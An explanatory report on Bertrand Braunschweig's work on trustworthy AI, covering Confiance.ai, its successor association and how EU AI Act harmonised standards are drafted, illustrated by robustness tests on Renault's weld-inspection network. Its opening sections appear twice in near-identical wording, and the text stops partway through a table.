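# Bertrand Braunschweig on AI standards, certification and the EU AI Act

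## Braunschweig's role and how the AI Act relies on standards

Bertrand Braunschweig is a French AI researcher who has spent much of his career running research programmes and institutes. He was scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French programme that developed methods and tools for trustworthy AI in critical systems, such as those in aircraft, cars or power plants, where failure can cause serious harm. He now works with the programme's successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association.

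The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, gives this work a legal setting. The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and sets requirements for a larger group, the high-risk AI systems, that must be met before anyone sells or uses them. This group includes software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in an electricity grid. The requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write rules under those laws. The requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system has to be robust, but the Act contains no test or pass mark for robustness. That detail is to come from European standards, which are technical documents that experts draft and agree on in committees.

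### From Inria to Confiance.ai

Braunschweig trained as an engineer and took his doctorate at Paris-Dauphine University. He began in the petroleum industry, working on system dynamics and AI, according to the OECD's undated profile *Bertrand Braunschweig*. He then led AI research at IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy research institute, where he also coordinated international projects to define interoperability standards for process modelling and simulation. He had therefore worked on standards long before the AI Act, though of a different kind. Interoperability standards set out how programs exchange data, and connecting two programs usually shows whether they work together, whereas there is no such simple test for trustworthiness.

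In 2006 he moved to the French National Research Agency, which funds research projects, and in January 2009 he became head of its information technology department. He then moved to Inria, the national research institute for digital science, where he directed the Rennes centre for four years, advised the institute's president on AI, and directed the Saclay centre from early 2016 to early 2019. While at Saclay he also led a working group of France IA, an initiative on national AI policy, and a press kit from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research lists him among those who presented its report.

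According to slides from Inria's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019), the French government launched the research part of its AI strategy on 28 November 2018 and chose Inria to coordinate it, with Braunschweig as director of the mission. The aims were to keep France among the world's top five countries in AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research. This was Braunschweig's last documented post at Inria. His OECD profile gives a start date of December 2018, so the job overlapped with his last months at Saclay, but it gives no end date. In 2021 Inria published the second edition of its white paper on AI under his name. The 154-page survey later appeared in Spanish as Braunschweig's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2022).

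The Confiance.ai programme ran from 2021 to September 2024, according to *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, published by the trade outlet ActuIA. The dates of Braunschweig's appointment there are less clear. His author page at the Paris think tank Futuribles, *BRAUNSCHWEIG Bertrand*, gives his title as scientific coordinator but no year.

### The Grand Défi and its three pillars

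Confiance.ai was part of a larger state initiative, a *Grand Défi* or "grand challenge". The French government funds such challenges to encourage breakthrough innovations in fields it considers strategic. This one aimed to make AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The General Secretariat for Investment, a government office, steered it, and two state investment plans funded it, according to *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA* (2024) by Hub France IA, the French AI industry association.

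In *Building trust* (2021), Julien Chiaroni, who directed the Grand Défi, argued that developers of deep learning systems could not guarantee that their systems worked correctly. Errors matter little in film recommendations, but a driverless car that misreads the road can kill. He concluded that the whole chain needed revision: engineers had to design safe systems, someone had to assess them, and a regulatory environment had to exist in which they could eventually be certified. He also held that certifying an algorithm alone made little sense, because a system's behaviour also depends on the data, the hardware and the conditions of use.

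The three pillars follow roughly the same division. A white paper from the programme, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), describes Confiance.ai as the technological pillar and names standardisation and application evaluation as the other two.

The technological pillar was both an industrial consortium and a research project. Its thirteen founding partners included Airbus, Renault, Thales, Air Liquide, Inria and the CEA (the French atomic and alternative energies commission); Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022) gives the full list. Nearly fifty organisations eventually took part, led by IRT SystemX, a technological research institute near Paris. They spent the first year surveying existing methods and tools. They then worked from industrial use cases to build software components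 for assessing trustworthiness, and wrote guidelines and an end-to-end method for designing, integrating and evaluating machine-learning components.

AFNOR, the French national standards body, was responsible for standardisation. Its tasks were to define a national strategy for AI standards, strengthen French influence over their content, and involve companies and researchers in drafting them. AFNOR presented voluntary standards as a framework alongside regulation. According to its regional delegate Fauroux (2025), in *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l’IA*, the Grand Défi treats voluntary standardisation as a tool that generates trust, in support of the AI Act.

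The third pillar is the least distinct. Chiaroni had called for platforms on which evaluators could combine simulation with test scenarios typical of a system's real conditions, but he did not say how many tests would be enough. Hub France IA assigns both the "technological and applied" work to Confiance.ai, while the programme's own white paper treats application evaluation as separate. Both accounts describe standardisation as a separate assignment. Braunschweig was responsible for the science of the first pillar, and AFNOR was responsible for the French position on AI standards.

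In practice the pillars overlapped. According to *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the programme's teams built the constraints they expected from European regulation into their methods and contributed technical material in support of standards. Some partners also sat on standards committees. The CEA took part in committees at ISO, the international standards organisation, and at the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, according to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023).

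However, a partner's seat on a committee does not show that Braunschweig himself had one. No public source places him on an AFNOR committee or on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the standards for the AI Act. According to *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, by two consultants at Danish Standards (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), JTC 21's chair in May 2024 was Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany and its vice-chair was Patrick Bezombes of France. The list of ordinary members is not public. It is kept on a members-only platform for reasons of data protection and copyright, according to a reply published by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), so an outsider cannot rule out that he attended. On the available evidence, he speaks about standards as a research leader whose programme supplied material for them, rather than as a drafter.

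### The European Trustworthy AI Association

The partners began planning for the end of state funding while the programme was still running. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) reports that at an event on 7 March 2024 they opened their methodology to outside users and announced a foundation to maintain it. The foundation became an association. Six organisations, including Safran, Thales and IRT SystemX, led a year of preparation, and the association was established in Brussels in September 2025 as an international non-profit. By November more than thirty organisations had joined, including research laboratories in Norway and Greece, defence companies and certification firms.

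The European Trustworthy AI Association inherited its initial methods and tools from Confiance.ai. Its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which Confiance.ai tested on about a dozen industrial use cases and the Association releases under open-source licences. The same document describes a working group that maps the field of standards and organises contributions to ISO, CEN and CENELEC. The Association thus handles both standards work and technology, which the Grand Défi had assigned to separate groups. The document, a call for members, also expresses the hope that companies which adopt the Association's methods early will pay less for compliance later, but no figures support this yet.

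Braunschweig has contributed to the Association through specific pieces of work, without a formal title. In November 2025, the Association and Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, issued a joint white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which lists him among its authors and contributors. It also lists him, under IRT SystemX, among the more than forty participants in the discussions behind it, who include staff of Safran and Meta. No sentence in such a text can be taken as his personal opinion. The same month, he chaired the programme committee of ATRACC, a symposium in Virginia on AI trustworthiness and risk assessment, with the Association as a sponsor. ATRACC's *Program Committee* page still gives his title as scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, although that programme had closed fourteen months earlier.

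### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

Under the AI Act, as in the EU's long-standing rules for products such as toys and machinery, legislators set the goals and leave much of the technical content to standards bodies. According to the white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), those bodies have to deliver requirements, test methods and forms of documentation that an auditor can check and another team can reproduce.

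## Braunschweig's role and how the AI Act relies on standards

Bertrand Braunschweig is a French AI researcher who has spent much of his career running research programmes and institutes. He was scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, a French programme that developed methods and tools for trustworthy AI in critical systems, such as those in aircraft, cars and power plants, where failure can cause serious harm. He now works with the programme's successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association.

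The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is the legal setting for this work. The Act bans a few uses of AI. For a larger group, high-risk AI systems, it sets requirements that the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must meet before anyone buys or uses the system. This group includes software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in an electricity grid. The requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but lawmakers must take them into account when they write rules under those laws. The requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system has to be robust, but the Act contains no test or pass mark for robustness. That detail is to come from European standards, which are technical documents that experts draft and agree on in committees.

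### From Inria to Confiance.ai

Braunschweig trained as an engineer and took his doctorate at Paris-Dauphine University. He began in the petroleum industry, working on system dynamics and AI, according to an undated OECD profile, *Bertrand Braunschweig*. He then led AI research at IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy research institute, where he also coordinated international projects to define interoperability standards for process modelling and simulation. So he had worked on standards long before the AI Act, though of a different kind. Interoperability standards specify how programs exchange data, and engineers can usually test whether two programs work together by connecting them, but there is no such simple test for trustworthiness.

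In 2006 he moved to the French National Research Agency, which funds research projects, and in January 2009 he became head of its information technology department. He then moved to Inria, the national research institute for digital science, where he directed the Rennes centre for four years, advised the institute's president on AI, and directed the Saclay centre from early 2016 to early 2019. While at Saclay, he led a working group of France IA, an initiative on national AI policy, and a press kit from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research lists him among those who presented its report.

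In his last documented post at Inria, Braunschweig worked on France's national AI strategy. According to slides from Inria's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019), the research part of the strategy started on 28 November 2018 under Inria's coordination, with Braunschweig as director of the mission. It aimed to establish France lastingly among the world's top five countries in AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research. The OECD profile dates his start to December 2018, so the job overlapped with his last months at Saclay, but the profile gives no end date. In 2021 Inria published the second edition of its white paper on AI under his name, a 154-page survey that later appeared in Spanish as Braunschweig's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2022).

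The dates of Braunschweig's appointment at Confiance.ai are unclear. *BRAUNSCHWEIG Bertrand*, his author page at the Paris think tank Futuribles, lists him as scientific coordinator but gives no year. The programme ran from 2021 to September 2024, according to *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*, a report by the trade outlet ActuIA.

### The Grand Défi and its three pillars

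Confiance.ai was part of a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), a type of initiative the French government funds to produce breakthrough innovations in fields it considers strategic. This one aimed to make AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The General Secretariat for Investment, a government office, steered it, and a state investment programme and the national recovery plan funded it, according to *Plateforme de normalisation de l’IA* (2024) by Hub France IA, a French AI association.

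Julien Chiaroni, who directed the Grand Défi, argued that a driverless car that misreads the road can cause a serious accident, while a bad film recommendation does little harm, and that developers of deep learning systems could not guarantee that their systems worked correctly. Chiaroni (2021) concluded in *Building trust* that the whole chain needed revision, from designing safe systems to assessing them and creating a regulatory environment in which they could eventually be certified. He also held that certifying an algorithm alone made little sense, because a system's behaviour also depends on the data, the hardware and the conditions of use.

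The three pillars follow roughly the same division. A white paper from the programme, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), describes Confiance.ai as the technological pillar and names standardisation and application evaluation as the other two.

The technological pillar was both an industrial consortium and a research project. Its thirteen founding partners included Airbus, Renault, Thales and Air Liquide, alongside Inria and the CEA, a large public research organisation. Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label* (2022) gives the full list. Nearly fifty organisations eventually took part, led by IRT SystemX, a technological research institute near Paris. They spent the first year surveying existing methods and tools, then worked from industrial use cases to build software components for assessing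 trustworthiness and to write guidelines and an end-to-end method for designing, integrating and evaluating machine-learning components.

AFNOR, the French national standards body, was responsible for standardisation. Its tasks were to define a national strategy for AI standards, strengthen French influence over their content, and involve companies and researchers in drafting them. AFNOR presented the arrangement as a regulatory framework paired with a framework of voluntary standards. In *Définir un cadre de confiance pour l'IA*, AFNOR's regional delegate Fauroux (2025) described voluntary standardisation as the Grand Défi's tool for generating trust, in support of the AI Act.

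The third pillar is the least distinct. Chiaroni had called for platforms on which evaluators could combine simulation with test scenarios typical of a system's real conditions, but he did not say how many tests would be enough. Hub France IA assigns the technological and applied work together to Confiance.ai, while the programme's own white paper keeps application evaluation separate. Both accounts treat standardisation as a separate assignment. AFNOR was responsible for the French strategy on AI standards, and Braunschweig for the science of the first pillar.

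In practice the pillars overlapped. According to *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the programme's teams built expected European constraints into their methods and contributed technical material to support standards. Some partners also joined standards committees. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) reports that the CEA took part in those of ISO, the international standards organisation, and of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

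The CEA's participation does not show that Braunschweig took part himself, and no public source found for this report places him on an AFNOR committee or on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the standards for the AI Act. *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, by Hilding and Fischer (2024), two consultants at Danish Standards, lists Sebastian Hallensleben of Germany as the committee's chair and Patrick Bezombes of France as its vice-chair in May 2024. The full list of members is on a members-only platform for reasons of data protection and copyright, according to a reply to the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), so an outsider cannot rule out that Braunschweig attended. On the available evidence, he speaks about standards as a research leader whose programme supplied material for them, not as someone who drafted them.

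### The European Trustworthy AI Association

At an event on 7 March 2024, while the programme was still running, the partners presented their methodology as a "digital common good" and announced a foundation to maintain it, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). The foundation became an association, which was established in Brussels as an international non-profit in September 2025 after a year of preparation led by six organisations, including Safran, Thales and IRT SystemX. By that November more than thirty organisations had joined, including research laboratories in Norway and Greece, defence companies and certification firms.

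The European Trustworthy AI Association started with the guidelines and tools developed in Confiance.ai. Its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) counts more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which the programme had tried out on about a dozen industrial use cases. The Association is releasing the methodology and the software under open-source licences. It also has a working group that maps the field of standards and organises contributions to ISO, CEN and CENELEC. One organisation therefore handles both standards work and technology, which the Grand Défi had kept separate. In a call for members, the Association suggests that aligning with its methods early may lower the cost of compliance later, but there are no figures yet to support this.

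Braunschweig's role in the Association carries no formal title but can be seen in specific pieces of work. In November 2025 the Association and Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, issued a joint white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which lists him among its authors and contributors. It also lists him, under IRT SystemX, among more than forty participants, including staff of Safran and Meta, so no sentence in it can count as his personal opinion. The same month he chaired the programme committee of ATRACC, a symposium in Virginia on AI trustworthiness and risk assessment that the Association sponsored. ATRACC's *Program Committee* page still gives his title as scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai, fourteen months after that programme closed.

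### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act follows a pattern the EU has long used for products such as toys. Legislators set the goals and leave much of the technical content to standards bodies. According to the white paper *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), those bodies have to deliver requirements, test methods and forms of documentation that an auditor can check and another team can reproduce.

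1. The law states the requirement. Article 15 of the Act obliges providers to give a high-risk system an appropriate level of robustness and to make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings.

2. The European Commission requests a standard. It sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. Robustness is one of ten topics in it, next to accuracy, cybersecurity, risk management, data quality, human oversight and others, and the request identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover.

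3. JTC 21 writes the text. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and apply through their national bodies, which in France means AFNOR. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft.

4. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to the clauses that deal with it.

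5. A provider applies the standard and gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements which the standard covers.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give technical form to a law's requirements. Its legal force comes from the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity if they doubt it. If a grid operator's supplier has followed a cited robustness standard, it does not have to defend its choice of tests from first principles. However, an authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence, and following a robustness standard creates no presumption of conformity with the requirements on human oversight.

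The effect also depends on the citation, so a document called a standard does not necessarily have it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 in preparation. Several of the published ones are technical reports, which inform readers but carry no presumption of conformity. Work on the standards for the Act itself has been slow, so CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed it up.

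Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must show by its own means that its system meets the legal requirements. Under Annex IV of the Act, the system's technical documentation must then describe in detail the solutions adopted. For robustness, the provider would have to decide which disturbances matter, choose the measures and thresholds, run the tests, and justify to an authority why the result is "appropriate". For certain biometric systems, a provider that doesn't use harmonised standards must also bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The Commission can fill gaps in the standards with its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

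How voluntary using the standards feels depends on the size of the company. AI suppliers at workshops that AFNOR and Hub France IA held in 2022 and 2023 expected that they would probably need the standards to be sure of complying, and they thought small firms could hardly afford to buy and apply them. The workshops had between 10 and 46 participants each and took place before the Act was final, so they record suppliers' concerns rather than actual costs. Hub France IA expected the standards to become the *de facto* requirements and gave this as a reason for French companies to join the drafting through AFNOR.

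## From trustworthiness principles to properties that can be tested

Before a standards committee can write a test for robustness, or for any other quality people expect of a trustworthy AI system, someone has to decide what that quality means for a given kind of system and how to measure it. Much of Braunschweig's published work deals with this step. It divides trust into trustworthiness attributes, properties such as robustness or explainability that engineers can specify and assess.

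### The five walls

Since 2020 Braunschweig has argued that AI is heading for five "walls", any one of which could halt its progress. He warns of a third "AI winter", after two periods in the 1970s and 1990s when research almost stopped for lack of money and interest. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) lists the walls as trust, energy, safety, human interaction and inhumanity. The energy wall is the power consumed in training large models. Human interaction covers misunderstandings, such as an ambiguous instruction that leads a machine to supply the wrong medication. Inhumanity is the lack of human qualities in machines, including common sense and a grasp of cause and effect. Confiance.ai did not work on the inhumanity wall because it seemed to need long-term research.

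The name of the third wall has changed. The 2022 paper calls it safety, but its abstract lists safety and security separately, and its discussion of this wall is mostly about attacks, such as tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misread it. *The five walls of AI, five years later* (Braunschweig, 2025) calls it "(cyber)security". The French word *sécurité* covers both safety and security, which may explain the change. The difference matters greatly for testing, because a safety test covers faults and accidents, while a security test has to allow for an opponent who searches for the worst case.

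In those slides, from a January 2025 talk, he noted many new research programmes on trust but also many remaining problems, including robustness and the false statements that generative AI produces. Criteo, the advertising company that hosted the talk, described him in its programme as co-editor of the forthcoming European standard on AI risk management. If that is correct, he has helped draft one of the AI Act's standards as well as leading research that feeds into them.

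### Trust as a list of attributes

In the 2022 paper, Braunschweig and colleagues treat trust as a combination of technological and sociological factors. The technological factors include the ability to check that a conclusion is correct, robustness to disturbances and the handling of uncertainty. The sociological ones include validation by peers, reputation on social networks and a label from a trusted third party. Confiance.ai concentrated on the technological factors and, according to the paper, "trustworthy" could in practice be read as "safe" in the programme's first phases. This was a reasonable choice for makers of aircraft and cars, but it means the early results offer little on fairness or privacy.

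Braunschweig and his co-authors credited ISO with "about eleven" objectives for trustworthy AI but listed fifteen, from reliability and privacy to duty of care and AI expertise. Reliability is a property of a system, data quality of a dataset and expertise of an organisation, so each needs different evidence. They wrote that the terms still needed precise definitions and a map of how they relate. Confiance.ai was working on a taxonomy, but it was "still not stabilized", so they used the terms despite their ambiguities.

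By 2025 Braunschweig's slides sorted trustworthiness properties into three groups: technical (reliability, robustness, precision and safety), interactions (transparency and explainability) and social (fairness, privacy and sustainability). In 2022 his sociological factors were reasons why people come to trust a system, such as its reputation. Fairness and privacy are instead properties of the system and its use, so an assessor can at least try to examine them directly. In November 2025, however, Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association still counted the lack of universally accepted definitions among the obstacles to consistent evaluation.

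An attribute such as robustness also needs limits, because no system is robust to everything. Engineers set these limits by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. For a driverless shuttle, it might specify roads, speeds and weather. A goal in the 2022 paper is for AI components to monitor where they are within this domain. This would require a definition of the domain that is "as formal as possible", an alert when the system nears the edge, and a mechanism that stops the system once it has left.

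### The weld that the factory did not trust

The paper's main example comes from Renault, which had built a neural network that judges from a photograph whether a chassis weld is sound, to help the human inspector. Renault chose a neural network partly because staff without software training could teach it new welds. The network classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it, and they had reason to be careful because these welds affect the car's safety. Confiance.ai therefore set out to build arguments that would persuade the managers to accept the system, which is a different task from making it more accurate.

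Some of those arguments came from robustness tests. The team degraded weld photographs in controlled steps by changing the lighting, blurring the image or simulating dead pixels in the camera. It measured how far accuracy fell at each step, which gave a curve of error against the size of the disturbance.

Judging from such a curve whether the system is robust enough requires knowing how it will be used. Braunschweig and colleagues left three questions to the owner of the use case: what kind of noise is relevant, what amplitude is realistic, and how the evaluation fits the quality requirement. Suppose that errors rise sharply once 5% of the pixels are dead. A factory that replaces a camera at the first dead pixel can ignore this, but a factory that checks its cameras once a year probably can't.

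The team also used several explanation methods to mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision. One of them, occlusion, covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how much the network's output changes. The resulting maps showed that the network relied mainly on a particular part of the weld. The team thought the maps could help a developer check the model, show an inspector on the line what had prompted a verdict, and perhaps convince a quality manager that the system decides "based on the right observation".

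That last step is the weakest. A network can base its decision on the right part of a weld and still classify the weld wrongly, so a map can expose a bad reason for a decision but can't show that the decision is correct. The researchers reported that none of the dozen or so explanation methods and tools they had tested fully solved the problem. These were first-year results, on applications of low criticality where a person might still make the final decision. The researchers concluded that mathematical approaches to robustness and explainability could help make a system easier to qualify.

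### From open questions to a score

Later work on the same welds partly answered the three questions. CEA-List reported that by March 2024 the programme's partners had used their robustness, explainability and monitoring tools on the Renault system, in the first end-to-end evaluation of the Confiance.ai method. It did not report any scores or say whether the quality managers had changed their minds.

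More detail is available from a public competition in 2025, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which gave entrants 22,851 weld images, of which only 500 showed defects. Its *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* is a technical document from the programme's successor and does not carry Braunschweig's name, but it shows what the route from attribute to test looks like in practice:

1. Choose an attribute, such as robustness.
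2. Turn it into a property of the system, for example that its verdict stays the same when the image blurs.
3. Build a set of test images that would reveal a failure.
4. Choose a metric and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the attributes in a weighted average.

Performance counted for 30% of the total, robustness for 25%, detecting unsuitable images for 20% and handling uncertainty for 15%. Performance on unfamiliar weld types and on gradually worsening images made up the rest.

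The organisers chose blur, lighting, rotation and shifts in position as the relevant noise, but the realistic limits were hard to define, even for one task in one factory with a fixed camera. These limits should follow from the operational design domain. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* sets them at rotations of 10 degrees either way and shifts of 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. The tests instead rotate images by up to 30 degrees, three times the limit, and shift them by no more than 20 pixels in each direction, a fifth of the limit. For blur, the limit is the point at which a human eye can no longer make out the weld. The organisers confirmed in their *FAQ* that the same criterion applies to light, although the domain also gives a numerical range for it. When an entrant sent them a dim photograph, they called it ambiguous.

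The link to the quality requirement is the most carefully worked out part. The system can answer "OK", "defective" or "unknown", and an operator checks every weld that it does not pass as OK. The protocol assigns a cost to each combination of answer and truth:

| | System answers "defective" | System answers "OK" | System answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
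| Weld is sound | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

One missed defect thus costs as much as a hundred false alarms. The table also implies a rule for when to involve a person. If *p* is the probability that a weld is defective, passing it costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, and answering "unknown" costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.0066, so a system that minimises cost should pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is below roughly 0.7%. That is about half the average defect rate in Renault's full collection of some 114,000 images. An engineer can design for this threshold and an auditor can check it, but it depends heavily on the figure of 3,000, which is a judgement about safety and money.

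According to the European Trustworthy AI Association, the competition's overall trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. But the industrial sponsor chose the attributes and metrics, and the organisers rescaled the marks so that a system with about 3% error would get around 90 on most attributes. The score can be used to rank the entries, but a quality manager can't use it to judge whether 85 is safe enough. None of the six attributes in the published score measures explainability, although the competition's home page announced metrics for it. The Foundation says inspection at the factory is still a human operator's job because of the legal side of user safety.

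### Accuracy, context and conflicting attributes

*AITA* (Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) is a preface to papers from a March 2023 symposium on assessing AI trustworthiness. Its seven authors, who include researchers from Thales, TU Delft and the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS, call accuracy alone "a highly misleading metric". The weld data also illustrate this general point, because 98.6% of the welds in Renault's full collection are sound. A program that passed every weld without looking would therefore be 98.6% accurate and miss every defect.

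They propose instead to specify attributes such as robustness, controllability, fairness and privacy, relate them to each stage of the system's life, and find ways to assess each one. Engineers know many of these as non-functional requirements, which describe how well a system must do its job. Most apply to any critical system, but the authors consider them particularly challenging for AI, where even test coverage is hard to measure.

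The attributes that matter and the values they should reach depend on the context. The preface lists the application's criticality, domain and expected use, and the people it affects. Privacy hardly matters when a camera photographs welds, but it would be central if the same camera filmed the inspectors. This makes it difficult to write a standard for all sectors. Such a standard can require a provider to choose attributes and justify the choice, but it can hardly set one threshold for both welds and job applications.

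Attributes also conflict. The preface gives no worked example, but the weld system provides a simple one. When it answers "unknown" more often, it misses fewer defects but saves less work. Braunschweig and colleagues offer no formula for such trade-offs, but they expect clear specifications to expose the conflicts and hope that engineers will then find designs that satisfy more of the requirements at once. That seems right for some conflicts, since better photographs would reduce both missed defects and "unknown" answers. But someone still has to decide other trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed defect, however much the technology improves.

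The authors write that engineers struggle to turn values into "concrete standards" that an assessor can apply, and they call collaboration with researchers from the social sciences and humanities a central challenge. "Standards" here means criteria for judging a system, whether or not CEN or ISO publishes them. The hiring software that the AI Act classes as high-risk shows the difficulty. A statistician can measure whether it selects men and women at equal rates, or whether it makes mistakes about each equally often, but statistics can't determine which of these ideas of fairness to use. In the preface, the authors identify the need for such work but don't set out a method. Responsible AI UK and the Association had no method in 2025 either, when they described linking principles to measurable factors as a human task, done case by case.

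### The 2025 symposium

In November 2025 Braunschweig and Brian Hu, of the American software company Kitware, co-chaired the ATRACC symposium in Virginia, which had 38 participants and 24 papers. Their summary appears in the collection by Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues, in *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall*. The summary mixes the chairs' own views with accounts of other people's talks.

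The symposium's chairs write that methods "must go beyond explainability" to estimate uncertainty, set bounds on what the AI can do, provide traceability and quantify risk. This appears among the symposium's aims, so it is a starting position and not a result of the three days. The organisers of RAi UK's *Artificial Intelligence Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment Scientific Seminars*, a series that Confiance.ai supports, use almost the same words. Kitware's *Advancing Trustworthy AI* (2026) states more bluntly that explainability alone "is not sufficient for trust". The better evidence is still from 2022, when a dozen explanation methods did not fully solve the problem. Speakers did not want to drop explainability, however. David Sadek of Thales kept it as one of his company's four pillars, with validity, security and responsibility.

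One session analysed trustworthiness along the dimensions of purpose, process and performance. Braunschweig and Hu name these dimensions but don't explain them. Kitware interprets purpose as clarity about what a system is for, process as how people build, train, validate and monitor it, and performance as how it behaves in real and stressed conditions. The tests on the Renault welds mostly covered performance. Questions about who labelled the training images, and how carefully, would concern process.

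The same session included RUM, which stands for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring. Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini present the method in *Introducing RUM* (2025). Two of them are at IRT SystemX, the institute that led Confiance.ai. They assess an AI component as one indivisible unit, from specification through operation to updates, instead of testing the model by itself. For the weld inspector, that unit would include both the neural network and the code that decides when to answer "unknown". They describe many of their metrics as "non-aggregative", which suggests a move away from a single trust score like the competition's. Braunschweig and Hu thought RUM should be particularly useful in difficult settings, but it has yet to build a record in industry, and the paper announces a series of articles still to come.

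Responsible AI UK and the Association say the operational design domain has brought significant progress in assessing classical machine learning, but they find large language models far harder to assess because they have so many possible uses. At the symposium, speakers disagreed about whether anyone will solve alignment, the problem of making such models act as people intend. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called for a new machine learning methodology that uses data covering rare cases and trains systems on as much variation as possible, so that they can recognise when something is new.

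Braunschweig and Hu ended with a recommendation about the sociological side of trust: AI researchers should consider experiments with human subjects to evaluate claims of trustworthiness. Renault, for example, could give inspectors the explanation maps and measure whether the inspectors catch more of the network's mistakes or simply accept its results more often.

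## How the European standards are written, and the French contribution

The tests on Renault's welds covered one factory with a fixed camera, and the engineers could ask the factory's staff what a missed defect costs. A European standard on robustness also has to suit hiring software and power grids, and a large committee has to agree on it. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter is one of the few public records of the committee's progress.

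### One standard's route through the committee

The first of the requested standards to get through JTC 21 is EN 18286, on quality management systems. These are the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act.

For their first two years, the experts worked from a request the European Commission made in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The Commission replaced it in 2025, after the Act was adopted. JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups for operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity, while another group advises on strategy. EN 18286 went to the operational group, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms.

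In June 2025 two drafts, apparently including this one, went to a ballot inside the committee. Both drew many comments, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, and the group then worked through them in meetings. A public enquiry on EN 18286 followed and closed on 22 January 2026. During a public enquiry, anyone in a CEN-CENELEC country can comment through the national standards body without being a member, although some countries close their consultations early.

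The national bodies normally make the final decision by formal vote. An engineer from a French company can argue for a clause in the working group, but AFNOR casts the French vote. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists EN 18286 among the standards published by July 2026.

A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The European Commission had not yet cited any standard for the Act in February 2026, when it described its procedure to the European Ombudsman. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides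 whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission now makes these checks earlier. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together. That November the Commission told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry. This should prevent a rejection at the end, but it also gives the Commission considerable influence over texts that it says it does not draft. The cybersecurity group, for example, began a full rewrite after the Commission identified what its draft needed to qualify for citation.

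### Where the drafts stand

The table compares the stage ETUC reported in December 2025 with the entry in Portail Qualité's July 2026 data sheet, the latest available. The data sheet lists only the committee's major documents.

| Subject | Number | December 2025 | July 2026 |
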